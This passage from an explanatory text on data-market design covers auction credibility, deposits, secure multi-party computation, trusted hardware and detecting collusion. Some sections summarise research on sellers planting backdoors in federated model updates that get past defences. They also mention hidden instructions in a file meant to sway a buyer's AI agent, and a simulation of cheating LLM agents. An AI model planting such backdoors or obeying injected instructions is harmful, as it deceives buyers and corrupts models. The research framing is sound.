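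Without the fine, a broker could profit by deciding afterwards which fake bids to reveal. Ferreira and Weinberg give an example with one real buyer, whose value, scaled to thousands of dollars, is equally likely to be $1,000 or $2,000. With a minimum price of $1,000, an honest auctioneer always earns $1,000. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of $2,000 and reveals it if the real buyer also bids $2,000, which doubles the price. If the real buyer bids $1,000, the auctioneer keeps the fake bid hidden and still sells for $1,000.

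| What the auctioneer does | Revenue if the buyer bids $1,000 | Revenue if the buyer bids $2,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the auction honestly | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Adds a fake bid, with no fine | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Adds a fake bid, with a $1,000 fine | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

With the fine, hiding the fake bid costs as much as the sale brings in, and revealing it loses the sale, so cheating brings no gain.

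Even an honest buyer loses its deposit if its internet connection fails between the rounds. The market can't simply cancel the auction when this happens, because the broker would already have learned some of the bids and could use them in the next attempt.

### When a deposit is large enough

The size of the deposit depends on how likely it is that a buyer would pay an extremely high price. If F(v) is the chance that a buyer's value is below v, and f(v) is the corresponding probability density, economists define the buyer's virtual value as

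φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

The best minimum price is the one at which φ reaches zero. With values spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, φ(v) is 2v − 10,000, which gives the $5,000 minimum used above. Regularity, the condition in the trilemma, means that φ never falls as v rises.

Ferreira and Weinberg's main result requires φ to rise by at least one dollar for every dollar that v rises. This means each one-dollar price increase must drive away at least as large a share of the remaining buyers as the previous one. Values that are spread evenly or follow a bell curve meet this condition. When it holds, a deposit equal to the best minimum price makes the auction credible for any number of bidders.

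If φ rises more slowly, very high values are more common and the auctioneer has more to gain from gambling on them. With several bidders, Ferreira and Weinberg can then guarantee only that the auctioneer gains very little by cheating, and this guarantee requires enormous deposits.

If φ doesn't rise at all, no deposit works. This happens when doubling the price halves the number of willing buyers, however high the price already is. The auctioneer can submit a series of fake bids, each far above the last, then reveal those below the real buyer's bid and hide the rest. With ten fake bids, it would earn at least 9.8 times the honest revenue. But the scheme depends on buyers who might pay enormous sums. Real drug makers have budgets, and Ferreira and Weinberg show that a deposit just above the most any buyer could pay is always enough. Such a deposit is practical only if honest buyers can afford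 to post it.

### What public broadcast changes

In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, all messages pass through the auctioneer, who can run the auction at different speeds for different buyers. The broker, as auctioneer, could tell Y that bidding had closed and ask Y to reveal its bid. The broker could then tell X that bidding was still open, and add a fake bidder whose bid depended on Y's bid. X and Y would each see a normal auction.

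*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2024) prevents this by having buyers post their commitments and bids on a channel that everyone can read, such as a public blockchain. The auctioneer can add messages but cannot delete, delay or change anyone else's, so it has to choose its fake bids before anyone reveals a real one. It can still refuse to reveal a fake bid, so the auction still needs deposits.

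With this change, a deposit can make the auction fully credible whenever φ rises by at least some fixed amount α per dollar, even if α is less than one. For n buyers and a minimum price r, Chitra and colleagues prove that when α is between 0 and 1 it is enough to require

r × (n/α)^((1−α)/α) × (1/(1−α))^(1/α).

The table compares the deposits that are known to be sufficient with two buyers. Smaller ones might also work.

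| How buyers' values are distributed | α | Deposit when the auctioneer forwards messages | Deposit with public broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, up to a maximum | 2 | The minimum price | The minimum price |
| Doubling the price leaves a quarter of the buyers | 0.5 | 6,400 times the minimum price, and cheating may still gain about 1% | 16 times the minimum price |
| Doubling the price leaves half of the buyers | 0 | No deposit works | No deposit works |

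A deposit of 16 times the minimum price is still a lot for a small company. Chitra and colleagues describe an alternative that combines deposits with an ascending auction and works for any distribution, but nobody can predict how many rounds it will take. They also assume that nobody can censor the channel, but as discussed earlier, the validators who order blockchain transactions can sometimes take bribes to leave one out.

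A data broker often wants to sell several licences at once. Lovén and colleagues note that the deposit auction also works for some multi-item sales, but not for every combination of goods that buyers might want.

### Coming back with a new offer

In Akbarpour and Li's model, the auctioneer has to finish the auction once the bids are in. Sornwanee (2026), in *Very Credible Auction*, objects that a digital platform can see the bids and then make a new offer, perhaps much later or through another company.

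This undermines the first-price auction. X bids half its value, so a broker that receives a bid of $5,000 can work out that the file is worth $10,000 to X. The broker then has an associate offer X the file for $9,999 instead of selling it at $5,000. X would rather accept and gain one dollar than go without, so its bid didn't limit what it would pay. If buyers expect this, they have no reason to bid in a way that reveals their values.

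Sornwanee shows that with a single buyer, the only option left is a fixed price, which doesn't depend on anything the buyer says. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10,000, that price is $5,000.

A smart contract could complete the sale at the auction price as soon as bidding ends, so that the broker has no chance to approach the winner again. But it wouldn't stop the broker from remembering X's bid when the licence came up for renewal. The deposit auction makes this worse because it shows every bid to the broker and all the other bidders. To keep the bids private, the market has to calculate the result without letting anyone see them.

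### Computing on numbers that nobody can see

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers calculate a result together while none of them sees the inputs. The usual method splits each number into shares. Suppose one farmer wants to buy 20 tons of a product and another wants 30, and three servers have to find the total.

The first farmer's computer picks a random number, say 7, and adds it to 20 once, twice and three times. It sends 27 to the first server, 34 to the second and 41 to the third. The second farmer's computer picks −4, does the same with 30, and sends 26, 22 and 18. Each server adds the two shares it holds, which gives 53, 56 and 59. These sums rise by 3 each time, so the number before 53 would be 50, which is the total of the two farmers' figures. No server has seen either figure. A real system does this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number,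 so that a single share reveals nothing about the original figure.

Any two of the servers could work out a farmer's figure by combining their shares. For example, 27 and 34 are enough to recover 20. The method therefore keeps the figures secret only if the servers belong to organisations that won't collude. The servers can also multiply and compare hidden numbers, but they have to exchange messages to do so, which makes these operations much slower.

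### The Danish sugar-beet auction

In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe what they believe was the first large practical use of this method. Several thousand Danish farmers each had a contract to deliver a certain amount of sugar beet to Danisco, the country's only sugar beet processor. When the European Union cut its support for sugar beet, the industry needed a national market where farmers could trade these contracts, so that production would move to the farms where it paid best.

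The farmers didn't want Danisco to run the auction because their bids would show how productive and well off they were, and Danisco could use that when it renegotiated their contracts. But Danisco had to be involved, because it administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy as a trusted auctioneer would have been very expensive.

Instead, Danisco, the growers' association and a research project each ran one of three servers. Every farmer stated how much he would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and a program on his computer split these numbers into encrypted shares. After the deadline, a representative of each organisation plugged in a memory stick holding that organisation's secret key and entered a password.

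The servers then searched for the price at which supply came closest to demand. They added up the hidden bids at the middle price and revealed only whether supply or demand was larger. If demand was larger, the right price had to be higher, so they moved to the middle of the upper half, and so on. Searching 4,000 prices this way takes about 12 comparisons. The comparisons revealed nothing beyond the final price, because anyone who knows that price can work out their results.

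The auction on 14 January 2008 had 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) counts some 2,400 bids, probably because each farmer could submit one bid to buy and another to sell. The researchers didn't time the real auction because they had promised to compute only the result. In tests on the same three laptops, they processed random bids from up to 3,000 farmers in under 90 minutes. With 500 or more farmers, decrypting the shares took longer than finding the price.

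Of the bidders surveyed, 78% agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential. The organisers had already run a second auction by the time Bogetoft and colleagues wrote their account.

The design relied on all three organisations following the instructions and no two pooling their shares. That was plausible because Danisco and the growers had opposing interests, and none of the three seriously suspected the others of planning an attack. A data market could copy the arrangement by giving one server to the pharmacies, one to the drug makers and one to the broker. This would not protect the data if the broker secretly controlled two of the servers.

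Secrecy also makes invented bids much less useful. A broker could still enter a fake bidder, but it would have to choose the fake bid without knowing X's bid and couldn't withdraw it later. The fake bid would act as a higher minimum price, which earns nothing extra if the minimum is already the best one.

### What the result gives away

Even a perfectly secret calculation reveals its answer. When X wins a second-price auction against Y, its only rival, and pays $8,000, it learns that Y bid $8,000. With 50 bidders, X would learn only that one of the others had bid that amount.

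Answers about data can reveal individual records. Suppose a buyer asks for the average dose of 100 patients and receives 20.0 milligrams, then asks for the average without one patient and receives 19.9. That patient's dose must be 100 × 20.0 − 99 × 19.9 = 29.9 milligrams. This can happen even when the servers work correctly, so the market has to limit which questions buyers can ask or add random noise to the answers.

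The sugar-beet researchers rejected a simpler system in which one organisation would remove the names from the bids and another would read them to find the price. They did so because even anonymous bids would have shown how much farmers wanted to trade at every other price, and a monopolist like Danisco could use that information to set its own prices.

### Protected hardware and agents that forget

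A trusted execution environment is a faster way to hide data. It is a protected area inside a processor where a program can work on data that even the computer's owner can't read. The seller first gets a signed statement from the processor identifying the program it is running. If that is the agreed program, the seller sends the encrypted data and a key that only the protected area can use.

Sterling, a marketplace that Nick Hynes and colleagues demonstrated in 2018, combines this hardware with smart contracts. Sellers attach conditions to their encrypted data, such as a price or a limit on what the results may reveal about individuals, and buyers must meet those conditions to train a model on the data. SDTE, a design by Weiqi Dai and colleagues, uses Intel's protected hardware with Ethereum. The buyer receives only the analysis it paid for, so neither the buyer nor the broker ever has raw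 data to resell.

*NDAI Agreements*, by Stephenson and colleagues, proposes using this hardware to get around Arrow's paradox when an inventor sells an idea to an investor. Each side sends an AI agent into the protected area, where the inventor's agent can safely disclose the idea. If the agents agree on a price, the investor pays and receives the invention. If they don't, the hardware erases everything and the investor's agent forgets what it saw, which a human investor can't do on demand.

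AI agents make mistakes, so the investor sets a maximum payment and the inventor sets a minimum price. Stephenson and colleagues find that these limits preserve most of the benefit. They also consider inventions so valuable that breaking into the hardware protecting them would be worth the expense. Disclosing part of such an invention is still better than disclosing nothing.

The same arrangement could let X's agent read the pharmacies' whole file before making an offer. The agent should be able to report only a price or a refusal, because a written explanation could include records from the file. X learns something about the file even from a refusal. A dishonest seller might also hide instructions in the file to persuade the buyer's agent that the data is valuable.

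Peng and colleagues point out that protected hardware requires additional trust and is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secret data from physical traces of the computation, such as how long each step takes or which parts of memory it uses. The market also has to trust the manufacturer, whose signature is the only evidence of what the processor is running. Bogetoft and colleagues object that a secure box still holds everyone's data in readable form, and that somebody has to install it, update it and back it up.

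### Testing a file without a trusted party

Peng and colleagues use multi-party computation to let a buyer judge a file before paying for it. The buyer and sellers split their data into shares and jointly calculate a score, such as how many of the buyer's customers appear in the sellers' lists. Added checks expose anyone who tampers with the calculation.

A seller could still enter a better file for the test than the one it plans to deliver. To prevent this, each seller publishes a fingerprint of its file beforehand, and the computation checks that the test file matches. Checking the whole file is slow, so the buyer can check a random sample of its blocks.

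The table shows times for three sellers and one buyer with 65,536 records in total. The second task tests a simple prediction model that the sellers have already trained.

| Check on the file | Counting shared customers | Testing a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Random sample | 2.4 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Whole file | 44 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The random sample covers about 59 blocks, which gives a 95% chance of catching a seller who changes 5% of the file, as in the earlier audit example. The tests simulated a fast local network, so the calculations would take longer between companies in different cities.

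As with FairSwap, a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the data is genuine. Some scores are also easy to inflate. A seller who claims to have a list of camera enthusiasts could raise its score by submitting every email address it can find, because the list would then contain nearly all of the buyer's customers. The buyer should also ask how many addresses are on the list.

Peng and colleagues assume that the buyer enters honest test data. They argue that a buyer who wanted to lower the price would find it hard to control the score without seeing the seller's file, and might ruin the deal. This argument is weaker when the score measures accuracy, because a buyer can lower the score by entering wrong answers, as in the earlier example about refills.

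### A mediator with fixed rules

A mediator also has less power if it can only carry out rules that the traders have chosen. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested this in a simulated market with 18 AI agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two. The agents bartered and could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing.

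Before trading began, the agents proposed and voted on rules for what a mediator should do when both sides of a trade chose to use it, and when only one did. The mediator could complete the trade as proposed, split the difference or cancel the trade. For each trade, the two sides then decided whether to use the mediator, which charged nothing. If both sides used it, neither could cheat.

The researchers added 16 traders programmed to cheat. Over 200 rounds, the honest agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades and scored an average of 1,556 points, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk to each other. Binding contracts with penalties led to a lower average than talk alone, 1,130, partly because agents often refused to sign them. When the researchers replaced the simple cheaters with AI agents and improved their instructions over six versions, the most damaging version reduced the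 honest agents' score by 13.3%.

The results are rough because Ng and Shen ran each version only once and used only one model. One version of the cheating AI agents raised the honest agents' score by 14%, which suggests that chance could account for differences of this size. The mediator was part of the simulation's software, so it could not break the rules. The experiment shows that traders may choose to use an honest mediator when they are free to refuse, but a real market still has to make sure that the mediator is honest.

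### Choosing a design

An ascending auction with a payment record that both sides can read is probably enough for a file that interests only two or three buyers. Multi-party computation is worth the extra work when the bids are sensitive and participating organisations with opposing interests can run the servers. Protected hardware suits larger computations, as long as breaking into it would cost more than the data is worth.

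| Design | Most useful when | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Buyers are experienced and the sale must be quick | Charging the winner more than it bid | Buyers misjudge their bids; the broker sells extra copies or returns with a new offer |
| Ascending auction | A few buyers have time for many rounds | Profitable fake bids, if the minimum price is right | The broker sells extra copies |
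| Sealed bids with deposits | Buyers want to bid honestly in only two rounds | Profitable fake bids, if deposits are large enough | Buyers can't afford the deposits; everybody sees the bids |
| Deposits with public broadcast | Buyers share a channel that nobody can censor | Fake bids based on what others have revealed | Somebody bribes the people who run the channel |
| Multi-party computation | Organisations with opposing interests can run the servers | Anyone reading the bids or data | Servers collude; inputs are false; the answer reveals too much |
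| Trusted execution environment | The computation is large, or AI agents must inspect the data | The computer's owner reading the data | Side-channel attacks; a dishonest manufacturer; false inputs |
| Private usefulness test | A buyer wants to test a file before paying | Inflated calculations and switched files | The seller invents the data; the buyer enters wrong answers |
| Optional mediator with fixed rules | Either side might fail to deliver | Cheating in trades where both sides use the mediator | The operator breaks the rules |

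## Finding and deterring collusion

A rule that stops each participant from cheating alone may fail against a group that colludes. For example, a second-price auction gives drug maker X no reason to bid low when it acts alone, but X can still pay drug maker Y not to bid.

### Buyers who share one copy

Suppose three hospitals in different cities each value a dataset at $50, and the price is $40. If each buys a copy, the seller receives $120 and each hospital gains $10. If one hospital buys a copy and shares it with the other two, the seller receives $40. If the hospitals split that cost, each pays about $13 and gains about $37. Sharing therefore shifts $80 from the seller to the hospitals.

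In an ordinary bidding ring, only one member gets the goods. If Y agrees not to bid for the pharmacies' exclusive licence, X pays the minimum price of $5,000 instead of $8,000. The minimum price limits the ring's saving to $3,000. X has to compensate Y, which gets no data, and Y has to trust X to pay.

Hospitals that share a copy don't need side payments, because none of them loses by sharing. The saving also grows with every new member, so a group of ten would cost the seller $360. The seller could recover its loss from the three hospitals by charging $120 a copy, but that would drive away every hospital that buys only for itself.

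Buyers are most tempted to share data when they don't compete with each other. X and Y have less reason to share if they are rivals and the data loses much of its value once both have it.

A watermark is the best evidence of sharing. Sales records are weaker, since a hospital that asks about a dataset and never buys it may have lost interest. The seller can also make sharing less attractive by offering a group licence. If all three hospitals can use the data legally for $100, sharing a single copy saves them $60 instead of $80, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

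### Private deals and sham sales

A buyer and seller who trust each other may trade privately to avoid the mediator's commission (see the section on escrow). On the pharmacies' $8,000 sale, they would have $800 in savings to share.

Suppose X thinks a private deal has a 15% chance of going wrong and costing it the full $8,000. Escrow is then worth $1,200 to X, which is more than the commission. After several successful trades, X might put the risk at 1%, making escrow worth only $80. A platform can therefore keep more of its established pairs by cutting the commission on repeat trades to about 1%.

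A contract can also require commission on private deals for a year after the platform introduces the two sides, but the platform has to find out about those deals. One sign is that a pair stops trading with each other on the platform while both keep trading there with other partners.

The money in a wash trade between allies ends up where it started, so the main cost is the commission. Suppose a new platform charges a 5% commission and, to attract business, shares $1,000 a week among sellers in proportion to their sales. Honest sales are $10,000 a week, so each dollar of sales earns 10 cents in rewards. A newcomer that buys $4,000 of its own data pays $200 in commission and collects $286 in rewards. The honest sellers' rewards fall from $1,000 to $714.

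If others copy this, sham sales remain profitable until the reward falls to five cents per dollar. By then, half of all sales are fake. The platform can prevent this by keeping the reward per dollar below the commission, so that it refunds only part of what the seller paid in commission. Here, that means paying out less than $500 a week.

Wash trades that build a reputation need a different remedy. Twenty sham sales at $100 each cost only $100 in commission, and the record they create could help a seller pass off a worthless file for $2,400. The platform could give less weight to ratings from buyers who have bought only from that seller. It should also check whether the buyer downloaded the file and whether the payment came from an account the seller had funded.

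### Who gets paid for model updates

Collusion among sellers is harder to detect when they sell model updates, because the broker never sees the records used to produce them. Song and colleagues tested how well existing defences direct payment to honest sellers in such a market.

In the main experiment, ten sellers train a shared model on their own records. In each round, the broker uses a selection rule to choose which updates to accept, and pays the sellers who sent them. Three of the sellers cheat by planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a particular mark, such as a small patch on a photograph. Otherwise they try to look helpful so that the broker keeps paying them.

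The researchers compared plain averaging, which accepts everybody, with 11 rules meant to protect a model from bad updates. They used five datasets: photographs of objects, handwritten characters, written questions, hospital discharge records and shopping records.

Six of the 11 rules never reject a seller. They trim or reweight the numbers inside the updates, so all three cheats receive full pay. The other five accept or reject whole updates. FLTrust compares each update with one the buyer calculates from its own data, while MartFL looks for groups of similar updates. The table shows the results for photographs.

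| Selection rule | Honest sellers accepted | Cheats accepted | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| FLTrust | 98.6% | 96.1% | 48.4% |
| DeepSight | 95.3% | 92.8% | 46.9% |
| MartFL | 62.5% | 42.3% | 46.9% |
| Bulyan | 72.4% | 97.8% | 10.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 17.7% | 58.6% | 19.1% |

With ten sellers, no setting the researchers tried on the photographs kept accuracy at 40% or more while accepting at most 20% of the cheats. Results were better on some other datasets. Multi-Krum rejected every cheat on the handwriting and the hospital records, but also rejected 57% of the honest sellers. Accuracy barely changed on the handwriting but fell from 61% to about 50% on the hospital records.

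### Why an accurate model can hide bad payments

A buyer who tests only the finished model may never notice that the wrong sellers are getting paid. A backdoor affects only marked inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal it. With FLTrust on the handwriting data, the model was 89% accurate, as good as with plain averaging, but the backdoor worked 99.9% of the time.

FLTrust can also accept a cheat's update but give it almost no weight, so the seller gets paid even though the update has little effect on the model. MartFL rejected more than a third of the honest updates on the photographs, but accuracy stayed about the same, presumably because other sellers supplied similar information.

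These rules treat unusual updates as suspicious. If pharmacy B serves a farming district and dispenses drugs that city pharmacies rarely stock, its update will differ from theirs. A buyer may want the update for that reason, but the rules may reject it as an error. Colluding sellers can make their updates look as typical as they like, so the rules may not catch them.

In a test of MartFL, the broker accepted colluding sellers' updates 80% of the time when the sellers estimated what a typical honest update looked like, and 98% of the time when they knew exactly what one looked like. A single cheat who learned by watching which updates earned money was accepted about 60% of the time after 11 to 20 rounds. Song and colleagues estimate that this cheat breaks even after about 31 rounds, but their calculation subtracts the income lost in the early rounds twice, and if sending an update costs nothing,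 the cheat profits from the first payment.

Changing the payment formula didn't solve the problem. When the broker paid sellers in proportion to the weight FLTrust gave their updates, the cheating sellers received 24.6% of the revenue, not much less than their 30% share of the sellers. Under MartFL, payments based on estimated Shapley values would have given them 49%.

A larger market helped. With 100 sellers, 30 of them cheats, MartFL accepted 80% of the honest sellers and only 12% of the cheats. The cheats' share of the payments fell from about 22% to 6%, a large improvement for a buyer worried about wasted money. Song and colleagues argue that the larger market brought no real improvement, because the average number of cheats paid in each round rose from 1.3 to 3.6, but the number of honest sellers paid rose much faster. The backdoor still worked a third of the time, which is a serious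 problem if the model diagnoses patients.

Rejecting honest sellers can also drive them out of the market. The researchers ran five tasks in a row and let honest sellers leave after several unpaid rounds. Under MartFL, only cheats remained when honest sellers left after two unpaid rounds. When honest sellers waited for five unpaid rounds before leaving, five of the seven stayed. The simulation assumed that cheats never leave, which probably exaggerates the effect.

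Honest sellers who add random noise to their updates to protect patients' privacy fare even worse. At the strictest privacy setting, FLTrust's acceptance rate for honest sellers fell from 99.7% to 51%, and MartFL's fell from 64% to 37%. Song and colleagues recommend that sellers post deposits, but a market that confiscated deposits for unusual updates would punish sellers who protect privacy. The researchers suggest checking instead whether an update varies more than the seller's stated privacy noise can explain.

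### Buyers who favour their own sellers

The buyer can also cheat under a rule like FLTrust, because the buyer supplies the reference that the broker uses to decide which updates to accept. Suppose a hospital secretly owns one of the clinics selling to it. If the hospital distorts the reference in that clinic's favour, the broker rejects more updates from the other clinics. The hospital then pays those clinics less, and it gets back whatever it pays its own. The other clinics may eventually leave, which would give the hospital more power over those that remain.

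In the benchmark, a biased reference raised the favoured seller's acceptance rate to 100%, while honest sellers' rates fell to between 40% and 70%. Protected hardware would not have prevented this, because it would have applied the rule correctly to the biased reference.

The same attack had no effect on MartFL, which relies on comparing sellers with each other, but colluding sellers can exploit that comparison to beat it. A broker therefore has to judge whether a dishonest buyer or a ring of sellers is the greater threat. The broker could also keep a copy of every reference so that an auditor can repeat the selection with neutral data, such as an insurer's records.

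### Bribing the computers that score data

*D2M* pays 70% of the buyer's bid to sellers and 30% to validators, the computers that check and score the sellers' work. It starts with a small, randomly chosen group of validators. If they don't agree strongly enough, it adds larger groups until enough of them do. If a seller bribes the first group, a later one may therefore overrule it. Validators who supported the false result lose their fee.

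Let S be the sellers' share of the bid and V the validators' share. A bribe has a chance β of working, and would raise the seller's quality score from q to q′. A bribed validator has a chance p of losing its fee. According to *D2M*, honesty is the best plan for everyone when

β(q′ − q)S ≤ pV.

The left side is the seller's expected gain from the false score before paying any bribes, and the right side is the validators' expected loss in fees. When the condition holds, the colluders lose money as a group, so no bribe can benefit both the seller and the validators.

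Suppose X bids $8,000, so that S is $5,600 and V is $2,400. Fifty validators split V and earn $48 each. Raising a seller's score from 0.3 to 0.9 would earn the seller another $3,360, so the seller would pay each validator a bribe of up to $67.20. If validators lose their fee whenever the bribe fails, p equals 1 − β.

| Chance that the bribe works | Least a validator would accept | Most the seller would pay | Result |
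|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $192 | $67.20 | No bribe |
| 40% | $72 | $67.20 | No bribe |
| 60% | $32 | $67.20 | Both sides can profit |

The bribe becomes profitable when its chance of working exceeds about 42%, assuming the seller has to bribe all 50 validators. If 26 are enough, the seller can offer each one up to $129, and the threshold falls to 27%. Requiring a $100 deposit from every validator would then raise it to 53%.

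The weak point of *D2M* is that it assumes the chance of catching a bribed validator is high enough, without measuring it. In its experiments, accuracy fell by less than 3% when up to 30% of validators were faulty, but the faulty validators returned random or outdated results. Bribed validators would all return the same false result, which is harder to detect. *D2M* also leaves out collusion by buyers on the grounds that buyers want good data, but the hospital that secretly owns a clinic is a counterexample.

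### How competitors can coordinate through pooled data

Competing sellers can raise prices together without speaking to each other if they use the same mediator. Suppose pharmacies A and B sell similar files for $3,000 each. Both would like to charge $3,500, but each fears losing customers if the other doesn't follow. A broker that sees both price lists can recommend $3,500 to both. It can also warn A as soon as B cuts its price. If A matches the cut immediately, B gains few customers and has little reason to cut.

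RealPage, a software company in Texas, gives landlords daily recommendations on what rent to charge. Landlords don't have to follow them, but critics argue that the software's access to confidential data helps its clients charge the highest possible rent (Fortune, 2025). According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, plaintiffs also alleged that some features limited rent cuts, and that competing property managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted.

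RealPage's November 2025 settlement with the US government stops its software, with limited exceptions, from using competitors' private data when it recommends rents. The Justice Department (2025) explains that RealPage can still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from current leases. Data that old can show how rents usually change with the seasons, but not whether a nearby building has just cut its rents. A monitor will oversee the company for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025).

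MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May, and a later Justice Department document refers to the final judgment as entered. Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, and a court has approved settlements in that case, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court did not decide who was right. Some claims remain open. In September 2026 a group of states told a court that the federal settlement did not end their own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

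Agri Stats, in Indiana, did something similar with meat. The Justice Department says the company collected prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems and sent the processors detailed comparisons. DTN's *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (2026) notes that processors had to supply their own data to receive the reports. Restaurants and grocers couldn't get them. The government alleged that processors used the reports to find chances to raise prices and to adjust how much meat they produced.

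The government sued Agri Stats in September 2023 and proposed a settlement on 7 May 2026, the month the trial was due to start. Agri Stats would stop selling sales reports and private price information, and would stop reporting production, cost and labour data for individual companies or plants. It would have to offer most of its remaining information to meat buyers, and the settlement would limit how recent the data could be. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the settlement "a slap on the wrist" in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026). The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Farm Policy News published *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).

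Private cases over meat prices also continue. Martin (2026), in *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*, reports that chicken consumers asked a court in August to approve their own settlement with Agri Stats. Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit* reports that in October a judge let some buyers' claims over turkey prices go to trial against Tyson and another company, but ruled for other defendants. PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026) reports that a judge approved other turkey settlements in November.

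An operator can face legal action even if nobody agrees on a price. In the government's case against Agri Stats, the exchange of information was itself the alleged violation, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. Competitors can also distort the pooled figures. Three egg producers have settled claims that they raised prices by colluding to manipulate a benchmark, according to Law360's *Egg Producers Settle Collusion Claims From DOJ, States*.

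### When competitors tell a mediator the truth

Competitors have a reason to lie to a mediator who coordinates prices, because each wants the others to charge more. If reporting strong demand leads the mediator to recommend higher prices to rivals, everyone will report strong demand and the reports will be worthless.

*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) shows when a mediator can overcome this problem. In its main example, firms sell similar products and choose their own prices. Each firm privately reports either its costs or its demand to a mediator with no information of its own. The mediator then privately recommends a price to each firm, but the firm is free to ignore it.

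If the firms' private information is about costs, the mediator can't change anything. High-cost firms charge more, so firms will follow the recommendations only if those that report high costs tend to face higher prices from rivals. But low-cost firms gain the most from rivals' high prices, because they make more profit on each extra sale, so they would claim to have high costs.

If the information is about demand, the mediator can sometimes make honesty worthwhile by rewarding low reports with information. Each firm reports whether its demand is above or below some cutoff. When every firm reports low demand, the mediator sometimes reveals this. A firm that reports low demand learns more about what its rivals will charge, but on average they charge less. A firm with very weak demand accepts this trade because it gains the least from rivals' high prices.

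Suppose each firm loses half a sale for every dollar it adds to its own price, and gains r sales for every dollar a rival adds. There are n firms, and each unit costs C to produce. A firm's base demand, the amount it would sell if every price were zero, averages m and is never below L. If no firm would want to sell below cost, the mediator can help exactly when

m − L > [2m − (1 − 2r(n − 1))C] / [3 − 2r(n − 1)].

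Copying data costs almost nothing, so C is close to zero for data sellers. If r is 0.2, two sellers can communicate honestly only if base demand sometimes falls below 23% of its average, and three sellers only if it sometimes falls below 9%. Honest communication therefore requires very unstable demand and gets harder as more sellers join.

This result offers limited reassurance because it applies only when firms can lie. Agri Stats took its figures directly from processors' accounting systems, so the processors had much less room to lie. Dai and Merotto show that, whenever sharing information can raise the firms' joint profit, they can earn more by giving the mediator direct access to their data before they know their own demand or costs. The model also leaves out side payments and punishments for undercutting, both of which can help a cartel. A data market should therefore treat automatic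 feeds from competitors as a greater risk than voluntary reports.

### An auditor's procedure

The mediator may be part of the collusion, so an auditor should collect records from buyers and sellers as well. A practical procedure has five steps:

1. Keep every bid, including losing and withdrawn ones, along with messages, payments, account owners, file fingerprints, validators' scores and buyers' references.
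2. Choose the tests and the thresholds for suspicion before looking at the results.
3. Run the tests on all trades, and investigate a few random trades that pass, to see what the tests miss.
4. Check each suspicious case against a different kind of evidence.
5. Let the accused explain before anyone loses a deposit.

| Possible collusion | Pattern to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
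| Bidding ring | The same firms take turns winning | A firm that has just bought data doesn't need more |
| Buyers sharing a copy | One buyer's watermark turns up in another's file | A thief or the broker leaked it |
| Private deal | Regular partners stop trading but both stay active | The buyer found better data |
| Wash trade | The payment returns to the buyer | Two firms really do buy from each other |
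| Ring of update sellers | Their updates are unusually alike | They use the same software or suppliers |
| Buyer and favoured seller | The seller does much worse with a neutral reference | Its data suits this buyer's patients |
| Seller and validator | One validator always scores the seller higher than others do | That validator knows the subject better |
| Competitors using one mediator | Prices rise together after they join | Demand or costs rose for everyone |

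Some patterns of wins are very unlikely to arise by chance. If three firms are equally likely to win each auction, the chance that they take turns in a fixed order through nine auctions is about one in 3,300. But this assumes the auctions are independent. If each firm needs new data every third month, honest bidding could produce the same pattern.

In a market with many participants, many honest pairs will look like colluders by chance. A market with 100 sellers, for example, has 4,950 pairs. Suppose five pairs are colluding, and a test catches 80% of colluding pairs but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag about four guilty pairs and 49 innocent ones, so more than 90% of the accusations would be false.

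A second test with the same error rates would leave about three guilty pairs and, on average, 0.5 innocent pairs. This works only if the two tests make independent mistakes. Two measures of file similarity would probably flag the same innocent pharmacies, whereas payment records could distinguish colluding pharmacies from those that share a wholesaler.

### Penalties, leniency and rewards

The earlier deposit rule for a single seller extends to groups. Collusion doesn't pay on average if

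p × F > G,

where p is the chance of detection, F is everything the members would forfeit between them, including any gain they must return, and G is their total gain. The totals matter because members can compensate each other. The three hospitals gain $80 by sharing a copy. If they have a 20% chance of getting caught, a $100 penalty for each brings an expected loss of only $60, so sharing still pays. A penalty of $140 each raises the expected loss to $84. Fining only the hospital that bought the copy would have the same effect as long as the total is the same, because the others could agree to cover part of the risk.

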